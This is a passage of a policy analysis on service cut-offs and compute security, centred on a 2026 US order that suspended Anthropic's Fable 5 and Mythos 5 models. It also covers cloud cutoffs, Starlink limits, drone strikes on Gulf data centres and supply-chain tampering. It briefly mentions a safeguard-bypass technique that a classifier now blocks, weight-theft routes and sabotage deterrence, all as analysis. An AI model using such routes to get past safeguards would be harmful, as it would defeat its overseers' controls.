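Under US export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, or any organisation incorporated elsewhere. The letter required a licence for access to Fable 5 from anywhere abroad, even by an American in Berlin, and for access by any foreign person inside the United States, such as a German engineer on a work visa in Seattle. Anthropic could estimate where its users were and block those abroad, but it could not tell the engineer in Seattle from her American colleagues because, it said, it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

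Business customers made the problem worse. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a foreigner could reach the models without logging in to Anthropic, through an employer's internal tools or through agents that send requests on their own. Anthropic might know that a customer was an American bank, but not which of the bank's programmers had written a given request.

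The penalties also gave Anthropic a reason to block too many people, because wrongly blocking an American was bad for business but broke no export law. Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If 100 million of them were foreign and a nationality check wrongly passed one in a thousand, 100,000 foreigners would have kept their access, and each case could have been a violation.

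Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, since the shutdown extended the order's effects to many American customers. But Anthropic had a few hours to comply, and it is hard to see how it could have made a narrower shutdown safely.

The government could have written an order that was easier to comply with. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration generally exempted foreigners inside the United States from its controls on emerging technology because it worried about the effect on American business. With that exemption, Anthropic could have blocked access by region. Some users abroad would have disguised their location, but most people in the United States would have kept access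 to the model.

#### What happened on partner clouds

AWS customers had two ways to use Fable 5. With Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic ran the service and Amazon handled billing. With Amazon Bedrock, Amazon offered the model through its own service and kept customers' data on its own machines, in a region the customer could choose.

Anthropic had to ask Amazon to withdraw Fable 5 from Bedrock. In a status notice reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), Amazon said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". Amazon posted the notice at 9:26 pm Washington time, about four hours after the letter arrived. Other Claude models kept working. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, also lost Fable 5, and that sessions already under way began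 to fail.

A European company that had chosen Bedrock to keep its data in Europe would have kept its files there but still lost the model that evening. A foreign government cannot rely on a local data storage requirement to keep a service running.

Amazon's position was unusual because it resold and hosted the model, held a large stake in Anthropic, and employed the researchers whose report had led to the order. An intermediary's engineers may be the first to notice a fault in a product it resells. If they report the fault to the government, the supplier can lose control of the response.

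#### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The letter covered foreign employees of both Anthropic and those organisations, so nobody had to check nationality any longer. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 was the more dangerous version but returned first, probably because it had few enough users for officials to list them.

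The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 began to return the next day, about nineteen days after the shutdown. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed on 1 July that the model was responding to requests on Bedrock again.

In return, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more of ordinary users' harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about bypasses and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

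This settlement doesn't prevent a repeat. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that no technical fix is permanent, and Anthropic expects people to find more bypasses. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". Anthropic has proposed a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is, which officials could consult before writing another letter. Other agencies did not review the first letter. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

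I think R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, misreads the June case when it objects that export controls can only work where there is a physical chokepoint. Anthropic's servers were an excellent chokepoint, and the company stopped both models within hours, but it could not tell foreign users from American ones there.

### Is access to a model an export?

A licence requirement applies only if somebody exports, re-exports or transfers something. When a lawyer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question and gets an answer, it is not obvious that Anthropic has done any of these. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government could be trying to control.

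The model's weights are the easiest to defend as controlled technology, although the government was not enforcing its earlier control on them. Ordinary users never receive the weights, which stay on the servers, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees who work with them, including people it might need to repair the safeguards.

The models' answers do reach the user. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use other items, and the government could argue that working attack code meets this definition. But the letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers or identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone make or use.

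The letter seems to target access itself, where the government's case is weakest. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but only if it amounts to a "release". BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely having access to technology is not one, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. The 2009 opinion on cloud computing and two more that BIS issued in 2011 and 2014 also count against the government, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

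The government's best reply is probably that someone with enough access could train a rival model on the supplier's answers, a process called distillation, and so transfer much of what the model can do. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the EAR exclude from deemed exports even though an expert can sometimes recover the source code from it. Distillation also takes a great many questions, so it better supports limiting bulk use than treating one lawyer's question as an export.

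The letter relied on two legal provisions. One lets the government place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mondaq finds some factual basis for worrying about those services, given what the models can reportedly do, but no precedent for applying the provision to every foreigner. Anthropic might also have argued that Fable 5 was exempt as widely distributed software.

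It is unclear whether sanctions law would have served the government better. The Treasury already bans the supply of some cloud services to Russia, but the act that authorizes its sanctions protects the free exchange of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

No court had settled the matter when the controls ended. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The November rule on rented computing power doesn't settle it either, because that rule attaches the licence to the chips. A company that receives such a letter will therefore probably obey it before a court rules, as Anthropic did, and the letter can achieve its purpose in that time.

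### A rule about owners

Nine months before the government's order, Anthropic had imposed a narrower restriction of its own. It already refused service in China and some other places, but Chinese companies could use its models through subsidiaries abroad. On 5 September 2025 it barred organisations controlled by companies from those places, including any more than 50 per cent owned by them, directly or indirectly. It argued that Chinese law could force these companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use its models to build competing ones.

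No government required this. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that it would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

To apply the rule, Anthropic has to know who owns a customer's owners. Suppose a Chinese group holds 60 per cent of a company in Singapore, which holds 60 per cent of a software firm in Jakarta. Multiplying the two stakes gives the group 36 per cent of the Jakarta firm, which is below the limit. But the group can decide what the firm does, because it controls the Singapore company that controls the firm. The US Treasury follows the chain of majority stakes under its own 50 per cent rule for sanctions. A supplier that multiplies the stakes will miss some companies that a Chinese group controls. Either method requires the share register at every level, and an owner who expects the check can put shares in a friend's name.

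An ownership rule can also affect users who have no ties to the owner. ByteDance offered Claude to programmers outside China through its coding tool, Trae. According to press reports, Trae withdrew Claude in November 2025, so these programmers lost access through Trae whatever their nationality. The harm was small because they could still buy access directly from Anthropic or use a different tool.

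A supplier can check a company's ownership much more easily than a user's nationality. It can examine each company once, before it cuts anyone off, and doesn't have to identify the person behind each request. But small customers who sign up with a credit card may never be examined.

### European sanctions and an Indian refinery

On 22 July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, because the European Union had put the company on its sanctions list four days earlier. Nayara's staff lost access to Outlook email and to Teams messages and meetings. Nayara runs a refinery with about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity, and Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49.13 per cent of the company.

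Microsoft needed to know very little about Nayara because the EU had named the company. A majority-ownership test would have missed it, since Rosneft owns just under half. The cutoff affected the whole company, including people whose work had nothing to do with Russian oil, although the refinery kept running. Nayara switched to an Indian email provider in the meantime.

Nayara complained that Microsoft had blocked it without notice from its own data and from software it had paid for, and that neither American nor Indian law required the block. It sued in the Delhi High Court. By 30 July Microsoft had restored the services, and the court closed the case.

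The European sanctions were still in force, and Microsoft did not publicly explain why it could now provide the services it had just withdrawn. It may have decided that its Indian business could lawfully serve Nayara, or reached an understanding with European officials. An Indian customer that had checked only American and Indian law would not have expected the suspension. The EU is not Microsoft's home state, but Microsoft's subsidiaries, data centres and large revenue there were enough for European sanctions to lead it to suspend service.

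### One unit inside a ministry

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls. Much of the data was reportedly stored in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but an earlier review had found no evidence that the terms had been broken. Microsoft employees had been protesting against the company's work for the Israeli military.

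Microsoft ordered a new review. It said it relied on its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and did not look at the customer's data. The records supported parts of the report, including the military's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of a military unit's subscriptions. Other services to Israel continued, including protection against cyberattacks.

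This was the most precise of these withdrawals, because Microsoft dealt directly with the Israeli defence ministry and could see what each subscription used. If the unit had rented its storage from a reseller, Microsoft might have seen only the reseller's total usage. But the review took seven weeks, and the Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out within days of the first article. The unit therefore kept the recordings after Microsoft stopped supporting the surveillance.

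### A network that several states pay for

Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, has carried much of the Ukrainian army's communications since 2022. Its ground terminals report their location, so SpaceX can switch service on or off in small areas without knowing who is holding each terminal.

Near a moving front, limiting service by area can cut off the people it is meant to serve. Ukrainian soldiers who advance into occupied territory may lose their connection just when they need it. In September 2022 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to provide service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. His biographer first wrote that Musk had switched off coverage there, then corrected this to say that it had not been on. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered coverage cut that month in areas including part of the Kherson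 region, which disabled at least a hundred terminals during a Ukrainian offensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Other states pay for part of the service. Poland bought more than 20,000 of Ukraine's roughly 50,000 terminals, and its foreign minister put the cost to Poland at about $50 million a year. The US Defense Department has had its own contract since 2023. A contract can set terms for the service, but Poland can't reconnect a terminal that SpaceX has disabled. Payers can, however, cause a cut by accident. CNN reported that about 1,300 terminals Ukraine had bought through a British company went offline in October 2022 after nobody agreed to pay the fees, which were $2,500 a month for each terminal, or $3.25 million a month for all of them.

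SpaceX has also tried to limit what people do with the terminals. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones. A terminal on a drone and one in a field hospital send similar encrypted traffic, so location and speed are among the few clues SpaceX has to how a terminal is being used.

Russian troops obtained Starlink terminals through other countries and used them inside Ukraine. SpaceX could not block service by area without also cutting off the Ukrainians nearby. In February 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry gave SpaceX a list of approved terminals, and the company blocked the others. Many Russian units lost their connection within days. So did some Ukrainian units that had not registered their terminals in time, according to press reports.

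### The cut-offs compared

Under both Starlink's list of approved terminals and Lutnick's second letter on Mythos 5, the supplier stopped trying to recognise the people it should exclude and served only those whom somebody had already identified. Starlink's cut was quick and fairly precise because the Ukrainian government knew which terminals were its own. A supplier that may have to cut off part of its market could ask its resellers for a similar list when it signs their contracts. Many customers would dislike being listed, and the list could never cover a model's casual users. A supplier with a large public service should therefore still expect that a sudden order to exclude particular people will cut off many others too.

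| Case | Who decided | How fast | How precise | Who else was hurt | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The US government required licences; Anthropic chose a full shutdown | Hours | Not at all: every user lost both models | Americans, and customers of partner clouds | Mythos 5 partly back after two weeks; controls lifted on 30 June after new safeguards and promises |
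| Anthropic's ownership rule, September 2025 | Anthropic | At once on paper; about two months for Trae | By company, as far as ownership records allow | Users of tools that barred companies run | No public sign that Anthropic has withdrawn it |
| Nayara Energy, July 2025 | Microsoft, because of EU sanctions | Four days after the listing | One company, but all its staff | Employees with no link to Russian oil | Service back after about eight days, during a lawsuit |
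| Israeli military unit, September 2025 | Microsoft, after press reports and protests | Seven weeks | Particular subscriptions of one unit | Nobody outside the unit, as far as is known | Services stayed off; the unit had reportedly moved its data |
| Starlink limits near Crimea and Kherson, 2022 | SpaceX; it disputes the Kherson report | Immediate | By area | Ukrainian troops, in the Kherson case | Ukraine kept using Starlink, and the US government later signed a contract for service |
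| Starlink's list of approved terminals, February 2026 | SpaceX and Ukraine | Days | By terminal | Ukrainian units that had not registered | Many Russian units lost service; Ukrainian units could register |

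## Protecting equipment abroad from attack, seizure and tampering

A cloud company can shut out a customer only while it runs the data centre, and a location check is of little use if someone has altered the chip. An enemy can destroy equipment abroad, the host state can seize it, and a spy can tamper with it before it arrives. In 2026 Iran destroyed equipment at American data centres in the Gulf. The best evidence on seizure and tampering comes from aircraft and communications equipment.

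### Drone strikes on Gulf data centres

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, groups its data centres into regions. Its region in the UAE has three availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power, cooling and network connections. If one zone fails, the other two should keep the region running.

On the afternoon of 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, objects hit a data centre in one of these zones and started a fire. According to the public incident log of AWS (2026), the fire brigade cut the power, including the generators, and the company had to wait for permission to switch it back on. The design worked for about 17 hours, during which the main storage service and the systems of customers who had spread them across the zones kept running.

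Then a second zone lost power, and within minutes the company was also investigating trouble in Bahrain. The storage service could survive the loss of only one zone. Customers could no longer start new machines anywhere in the UAE region, and the control panel they needed to move their data out partly failed. AWS later confirmed that drones had hit two of its sites in the UAE and damaged one in Bahrain by striking nearby. Water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

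On 2 March the company expected repairs to take at least a day. By 30 April it expected several months, and in the meantime a second zone in Bahrain had failed, which took that whole region offline. On 15 September it announced that some data was gone for good. The outcome for each customer depended on where it had kept its copies:

| Where the customer kept its data | What had happened to it by mid-September |
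|---|---|
| Only in the first UAE zone to be hit | Lost |
| In other UAE zones, or spread across the region | AWS was still trying to recover what customers had not already copied out |
| Only in Bahrain, even across several zones | Lost |
| Also in another region | Safe, if the copy was recent |

AWS reported that most customers had moved out before the losses became permanent. Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* says the ride-hailing company Careem was fully running again by 3 March, two days after the first strike. EnterpriseAM found that organisations with backups in several AWS regions were unaffected. Several large banks had trouble with their apps and phone lines, although The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) said at the time that the cause was unclear. Some services had still not recovered six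 months later. The database company MongoDB closed its public notice about the two regions on 3 September to tidy up its status page, but said the problem "remains ongoing" (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026).

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they hit the Bahrain site because AWS ran work for the American military there. AWS declined to comment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Whether or not the claim was true, a bank that rents space in a shared data centre takes on some of the risk created by other tenants, and it usually doesn't know who they are.

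#### What a second copy saves, and what it costs

A recent copy in Frankfurt would have saved any lost data, but many Gulf customers had no such copy because the law discouraged it. The UAE and its neighbours generally require banks to keep customers' data at home. After the strikes, the UAE's central bank gave banks short-term permission to move some data abroad, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). By then, two of the three UAE zones had lost power, and customers had trouble retrieving data stored in the region. A regulator that wants banks to have copies abroad when an attack comes has to allow them in peacetime.

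The copy exposes the data to a second state's police and courts. German courts have jurisdiction over a server in Frankfurt, and if an American company runs it, an American warrant can cover it too. The bank can reduce this risk by encrypting the copy and keeping control of the key. It then has to protect a spare key as carefully as the data, because the copy is useless if the only key was destroyed with the original.

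If a developer has model weights in the Gulf, keeping a second copy also means that someone could steal them from either location. The developer may be better off keeping its master copy at home and treating the copy abroad as expendable.

A customer can't copy its chips as a backup, so if it has to keep working after a strike, it needs spare computing power somewhere else. If a company runs five equal sites at 80 per cent of capacity and loses one, the other four have just enough room to take over its work. A state that owns one large data centre has no second site to do this. Jesse Marks of the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory writes in EnterpriseAM that a big cloud company can shift work around its global network, but a government running its own machines can't do so easily.

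If chips survive an attack on a data centre, their owner might need an American licence to move them to safety in another country, since trucking them from Abu Dhabi to Saudi Arabia, for example, would be a re-export. The damage could also hide theft, because a chip that stops reporting may have burned or may have been stolen and sent to China. BIS could require the owner to account for the wreckage by serial number, but would have to wait until inspectors could enter safely.

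Protecting a data centre against missiles costs much more than protecting it against intruders. Security consultants told Forbes that fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million per site, according to EnterpriseAM. The upper figure is less than 1 per cent of the price of the hardware planned for Aolani in Malaysia. Fences don't stop drones, however, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that Emirati officials have hinted at underground data centres and that drone defences are another option. It also reports that more than a year after OpenAI agreed to take a fifth of the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, nobody had signed a lease. The war may not be the only reason for the delay.

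### The aircraft that Russia kept

In February 2022 Russian airlines were flying 515 aircraft leased from foreign companies, worth about $10 billion. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union ordered its leasing companies to end their contracts by 28 March. Russia banned the aircraft from leaving and let its airlines register them in their own names. Estado de Minas' *O que impede a devolução de mais de 200 aviões arrendados* (2026), a Brazilian report based on the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that 407 stayed in Russia. The owners got several dozen back, mostly because those aircraft happened to be outside Russia.

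Airbus and Boeing stopped supplying parts, software updates and technical advice. Bermuda, where many of the aircraft were registered, suspended their certificates of airworthiness. Even so, Russian airlines carried about 95 million passengers in 2022 and about 111 million in 2024, roughly as many as before the war. Those totals include aircraft the airlines owned, but they would have been impossible if most of the leased fleet had stopped flying. Mechanics took parts from grounded aircraft, and traders brought in others through third countries. Reuters traced at least $1.2 billion worth of parts that reached Russian airlines in just over a year from May 2022. The aircraft mostly kept to domestic routes and friendly countries, because a court elsewhere might have held them for their owners.

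The owners recovered money instead of aircraft. By the end of 2025 they had settled with the Russian side over 204 aircraft: 145 in 2023, nine in 2024 and 50 in 2025, according to Vedomosti's *Авиакомпании в 2025 году завершили страховое урегулирование по 50 самолетам* (2026). AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, announced in September 2023 that a Russian insurer had paid it $645 million for 17 aircraft and five spare engines. Just over 200 aircraft remain in dispute. Russia's transport ministry plans to extend the special rules until the end of 2028, and the owners say they do not expect to get the aircraft back, according to Estado de Minas.

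Owners also claimed on two layers of insurance, as Mondaq's *Double Trouble?* explains. The airlines had bought policies from Russian insurers, who passed most of the risk to reinsurers in London and elsewhere. The owners had their own policies, meant to pay if the airlines' insurance did not. Neither group of insurers agreed to pay, so the owners sued both. In June 2025 the High Court in London found that the owners had lost the aircraft through an act of the Russian government, and that their own war-risk cover therefore applied. The case concerned almost 150 aircraft valued at $4.7 billion, according to Trend's *Poisťovne musia zaplatiť miliardy prenajímateľom, ktorých lietadlá zostali v Rusku*.

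Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Russian Aircraft Policy Claims* (2026) sets out the insurers' grounds of appeal. One is that the judge should have asked whether the owners still had more than a "mere chance" of recovering the aircraft. The appeal was still pending in May 2026, when two insurers that had paid out about $350 million failed to make other insurers contribute.

#### Would chips go the same way?

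A chip seller has less to lose from a seizure abroad than an aircraft lessor does. If Malaysia seized Aolani's machines, Nvidia would already have its money, and the loss would fall on Aolani and its banks. An American cloud company that owns its data centre abroad is closer to AerCap, the aircraft lessor, because it would lose its own equipment.

Like the F-35, an airliner depends on its supplier more than a chip does. A host that seized chips could also use them without a safety certificate and without sending them to a country where a court might hold them, though it would still need engineers and power to run them.

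Delay hurts an owner of chips more than an owner of aircraft, because a chip loses much of its commercial value in about five years, while an airliner can fly for 25 or more. The London judgment came more than three years after the seizure, and chips recovered that late would be two generations old. Insurance is therefore more useful to a chip owner than a right of return. Ordinary property insurance generally excludes war, so the owner should check before delivery that its policy covers confiscation by a government as well as physical damage. It should also check which country's law governs a dispute.

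A data centre may hold more secrets than an aircraft, including customers' files and copies of valuable models. The owner can protect this data better than it can protect the machines, by encrypting everything on the disks and keeping the keys in another country. Soldiers who took over the building would then have the chips but be unable to read the data.

Russia also had less to lose than most hosts would, because Western governments had already cut off its supply of new aircraft when it kept the ones it had. A government that still expects more chips has a strong reason not to seize or tamper with the ones it already hosts.

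### What a host can promise

Some governments offer legal protection against their own interference. In a data embassy, one state keeps its data on servers in another, and the host agrees to treat the servers somewhat like a diplomatic mission. Estonia has kept copies of its core government databases in a Luxembourg data centre since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's approval. No Gulf state has such an arrangement abroad yet. Marks told EnterpriseAM that this is a lot to ask of a host, which must accept sensitive work on its territory that it can neither see nor own. Yasir Atalan of the think tank CSIS thinks moving government data will depend on reciprocity.

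Saudi Arabia has proposed to be the host. Its telecoms regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025, which would allow:

- a private hub, where a foreign government runs a data centre for its own use under its own law;
- an extended hub, where an approved company runs the centre and the foreign state's law applies to it;
- a virtual hub, where a company in Saudi Arabia stores customers' data, and the courts of an approved foreign state can issue orders about that data with help from the Saudi authorities.

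The private and extended hubs would each need an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the foreign state. Such an agreement could make Saudi data centres more attractive to a European ministry that does not want Saudi courts to access its files.

It could also complicate American export control. BIS inspectors in a private hub might need permission from both the foreign government and Saudi Arabia, and either might refuse to let them see what the machines were doing. The United States could address this by requiring access for inspectors as a condition of the chip licence, before the two governments sign their agreement.

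In a serious crisis, a host could break or cancel the agreement. It could also make the data centre useless without entering it, by cutting off electricity, cooling water or the network, refusing visas to foreign engineers, or pressuring local staff. It could ban the removal of equipment, as Russia did with the aircraft. The foreign state could complain to an international tribunal and might win compensation years later. The protection works best between states like Estonia and Luxembourg, which both belong to the European Union and depend on each other in many other ways.

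These laws also bind only the host country. Bahrain's 2018 law lets foreign customers keep data stored in Bahraini data centres under their own country's law. In 2026 Bahrain did not interfere with the data, but war damage destroyed it.

### Tampering on the way

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon and Syria. The Lebanese armed group Hezbollah had bought them because it feared that Israel was tracking its members' mobile phones. The explosions killed at least 12 people, including two children, and injured nearly 3,000. Exploding two-way radios killed more than 20 others the next day. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, later said he had approved the pager attack.

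The pagers carried the name of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, which said that a firm in Budapest had made them under licence. According to press reports, Israeli intelligence was behind the firms that supplied them. If so, nobody needed to break into a shipment, and an intact seal on the crate would not have shown that the pagers were safe. Hezbollah staff had reportedly screened some of them and found nothing wrong.

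In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 internal document from the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service. It described how staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to selected customers abroad, installed surveillance tools and sent the packages on. A photograph showed people opening a Cisco box. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama that such operations would destroy confidence in American technology. The company later said it had begun shipping some equipment to addresses with no visible link to the customer.

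The supplier was a victim in this second case, which also damaged its reputation with foreign buyers. Governments can use the same method to enforce export controls. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to end up in China. The trackers might help catch smugglers, but an honest customer who finds one can't easily tell whether anything else was hidden in the shipment. The practice also adds to existing suspicion in China that Nvidia's products contain backdoors.

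#### Seals, attestation and inspection

The cheapest way to protect a shipment is with numbered seals that show whether it has been opened. The factory photographs each seal and sends the pictures to the customer separately from the goods, so anyone who replaces a seal has to match both its number and its appearance. A skilled intelligence service may manage this, but it has fewer chances if the shipment passes through fewer stops and warehouses. For the most sensitive deliveries, the supplier and the customer can each send someone to travel with the goods.

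In attestation at installation, the customer compares each chip's identity and built-in software (firmware) with the manufacturer's list before the server joins the network. This should expose a substituted chip or altered firmware, but it may miss an extra part on the circuit board or in the power supply because it checks only the chip. The customer therefore also needs to open a random sample of servers and compare them with one it trusts. It should repeat both checks after repairs, because a repair technician has as much opportunity to tamper with a server as a customs officer does.

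The supplier and the customer may disagree about who should check the equipment. A Malaysian bank that fears American tampering gains little from a certificate issued by an American manufacturer. An outside laboratory that both accept could examine the sample, but it would need design information that the manufacturer regards as secret.

### Processing secrets in somebody else's building

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a cable, but the computer has to decrypt the data to work on it, and at that moment someone with access to the machine might copy it. Encrypted processing, usually sold as confidential computing, reduces this risk by having the processor work on readable data only inside a protected area and encrypt whatever leaves it. Nvidia has built this feature into its data-centre chips since the H100.

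A developer can use remote attestation to run a model abroad without letting the operator read the weights, as long as the chip's protections work. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a server at home. When a machine in Abu Dhabi starts, for example, it must prove that its chip is genuine and that it is running approved software before the server sends the key. If the developer stops trusting the site, it can withhold the key the next time the machine starts.

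Encrypted processing should stop a remote administrator from snooping, but a developer shouldn't rely on it against a host government that can take a server to a laboratory. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secrets from protected areas in recent Intel and AMD processors. They also showed that it could undermine Nvidia's attestation. The attack required physical access to a server and equipment costing under $1,000. The chip companies generally replied that they do not design these features to withstand physical attacks.

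Limiting the rate at which a site can send out data slows the theft of model weights over the network. Suppose a model's weights take up a terabyte. A site that serves 10,000 people at once, each receiving about 200 bytes of text a second, needs to send out only 2 megabytes a second. At that rate, copying out the weights would take nearly six days, even if the thief used the whole connection and every customer lost service. If the thief used a tenth of the connection to avoid notice, it would take almost two months. The limit gives less protection at a larger site, where it must be set higher to serve more customers, and it doesn't prevent someone from carrying out a disk.

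A 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, *Securing AI Model Weights*, describes five levels of security. The highest should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and they thought developers could not yet reach it. Reaching it would be harder still in a country where the developer doesn't control the guards, the power supply or the law.

The safest choice for the most valuable weights is therefore to keep them at home and serve foreign customers over the network. This adds a delay, because a signal from Abu Dhabi to Virginia and back covers about 22,000 kilometres, which takes at least 110 milliseconds in glass fibre. A user who waits several seconds for a long answer will barely notice the delay, though someone controlling a robot might. The developer could place smaller or older models abroad, since their theft would harm it less.

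This arrangement gives the host less than it wanted. Its citizens' questions go to another country, and it can lose the service overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026. A host that has paid for a large data centre will want the best models in it. The developer has to decide how much harm a theft of the model would do and whether the sales justify that risk. The home state may decide differently, since it also has to consider what a rival could do with the model.

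### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the vulnerability of data centres could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task.

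Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states have a strong reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence first. The rival may gain overwhelming military power or lose control of the system, and either outcome would threaten other states' survival. Those states could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run and, if these fail, fire missiles at power plants and data centres. A state that understands this will expect its rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, and will hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already roughly describes the position of the major powers. To make it more stable, they suggest that states agree on what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection.

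Many of the replies concern the comparison with nuclear weapons:

- A rival may not know when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a dangerous training run can look much like an ordinary one, and a breakthrough might come from better algorithms on the same chips. A state could attack too late, or attack a harmless project.
- Sabotage may only delay a project. Developers can keep copies of the weights and move to other data centres, and an attack does not erase what their researchers know.
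- Bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres could start a nuclear war. A government might not take that risk on the strength of a forecast, and if its rival doubts that it would, the threat does not deter.

Defenders of the idea answer that deterrence doesn't require perfect information, because uncertainty about where the limit lies can make a state cautious. Sabotage can also start small and without bloodshed. They add that the risk of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone adopts it as a strategy, so states should discuss it openly. This last point seems stronger than the claim that the threat will reliably prevent a race.

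The strikes on AWS support one part of the argument, because Iran put two cloud regions run by a company from a much stronger state out of service. But Iran was already at war and said the sites gave military support to its enemies. Nothing suggests that it wanted to stop a dangerous AI project. Most AWS customers also restarted elsewhere, which supports the critics. A large training run would be harder to move than a bank's website because few sites have enough chips, but its developer could resume from saved weights once it found enough chips elsewhere.

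Under the theory, a rival that wanted to halt an American project might prefer to hit a data centre hosting American chips in a third country, such as a Gulf state, because striking American soil would be far more dangerous. The host would suffer the attack for a project it didn't control and might not have known about. It has good reason to ask what its data centres will train, and to demand air defence or compensation for the risk. June Park told EnterpriseAM that it is valid to ask whether exposure to attack should affect access to chips. The American terms for the UAE mostly settle who may receive the chips.

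Burying data centres protects the host's investment from drones, but under the theory, a rival could see this as preparation for a project that nobody could stop. An American developer could avoid much of the problem by doing its most advanced training at home and using foreign sites to answer customers' requests. The host could then invite inspectors to confirm that no large training run was under way, though this would reassure the rival only if it believed them.

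## Deciding whether to threaten or carry out a cut-off

A supplier that can stop the next shipment of chips or close a customer's account still has to decide whether doing so would achieve its aim. If it only wants to keep computing power away from someone, such as a Chinese arms maker, a cut-off can succeed even if the target never changes its behaviour. When the supplier instead wants the recipient to do something, such as drop a customer or let inspectors in, it hopes that a threat will be enough, because carrying it out means losing sales and influence and may still not produce the concession.

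### Trade that only one side can do without

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) partly to explain how Nazi Germany had gained influence in south-eastern Europe by trading with it. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for only about 1 per cent of Germany's. Either government could have stopped the trade, but Bulgaria would have suffered far more.

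In Hirschman's account, a country's influence over a trading partner depends on how much the partner gains from the trade and how long and painful the adjustment would be if the trade stopped. It also depends on groups in the partner country, such as exporters, who earn their living from the trade and will press their government to keep it going. A supplier that wants influence should therefore sell on good terms, so that its customers have little reason to look for other suppliers.

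AI chips fit this theory well. A developer that leaves Nvidia has to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips and usually has to accept slower ones. Malaysia's data-centre operators, and the banks that lend to them, have an interest in staying on good terms with the US government. A hosted model, which the supplier runs on its own machines, is easier to replace because several companies sell similar models and a programmer can often redirect requests to another one within days. Switching takes longer for some users, such as a hospital that has to test the new model before doctors may use it. On Hirschman's reasoning, a supplier has lasting leverage over most chip buyers, but has leverage over most users of a hosted model only until they switch.

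### Bargains that weaken with time

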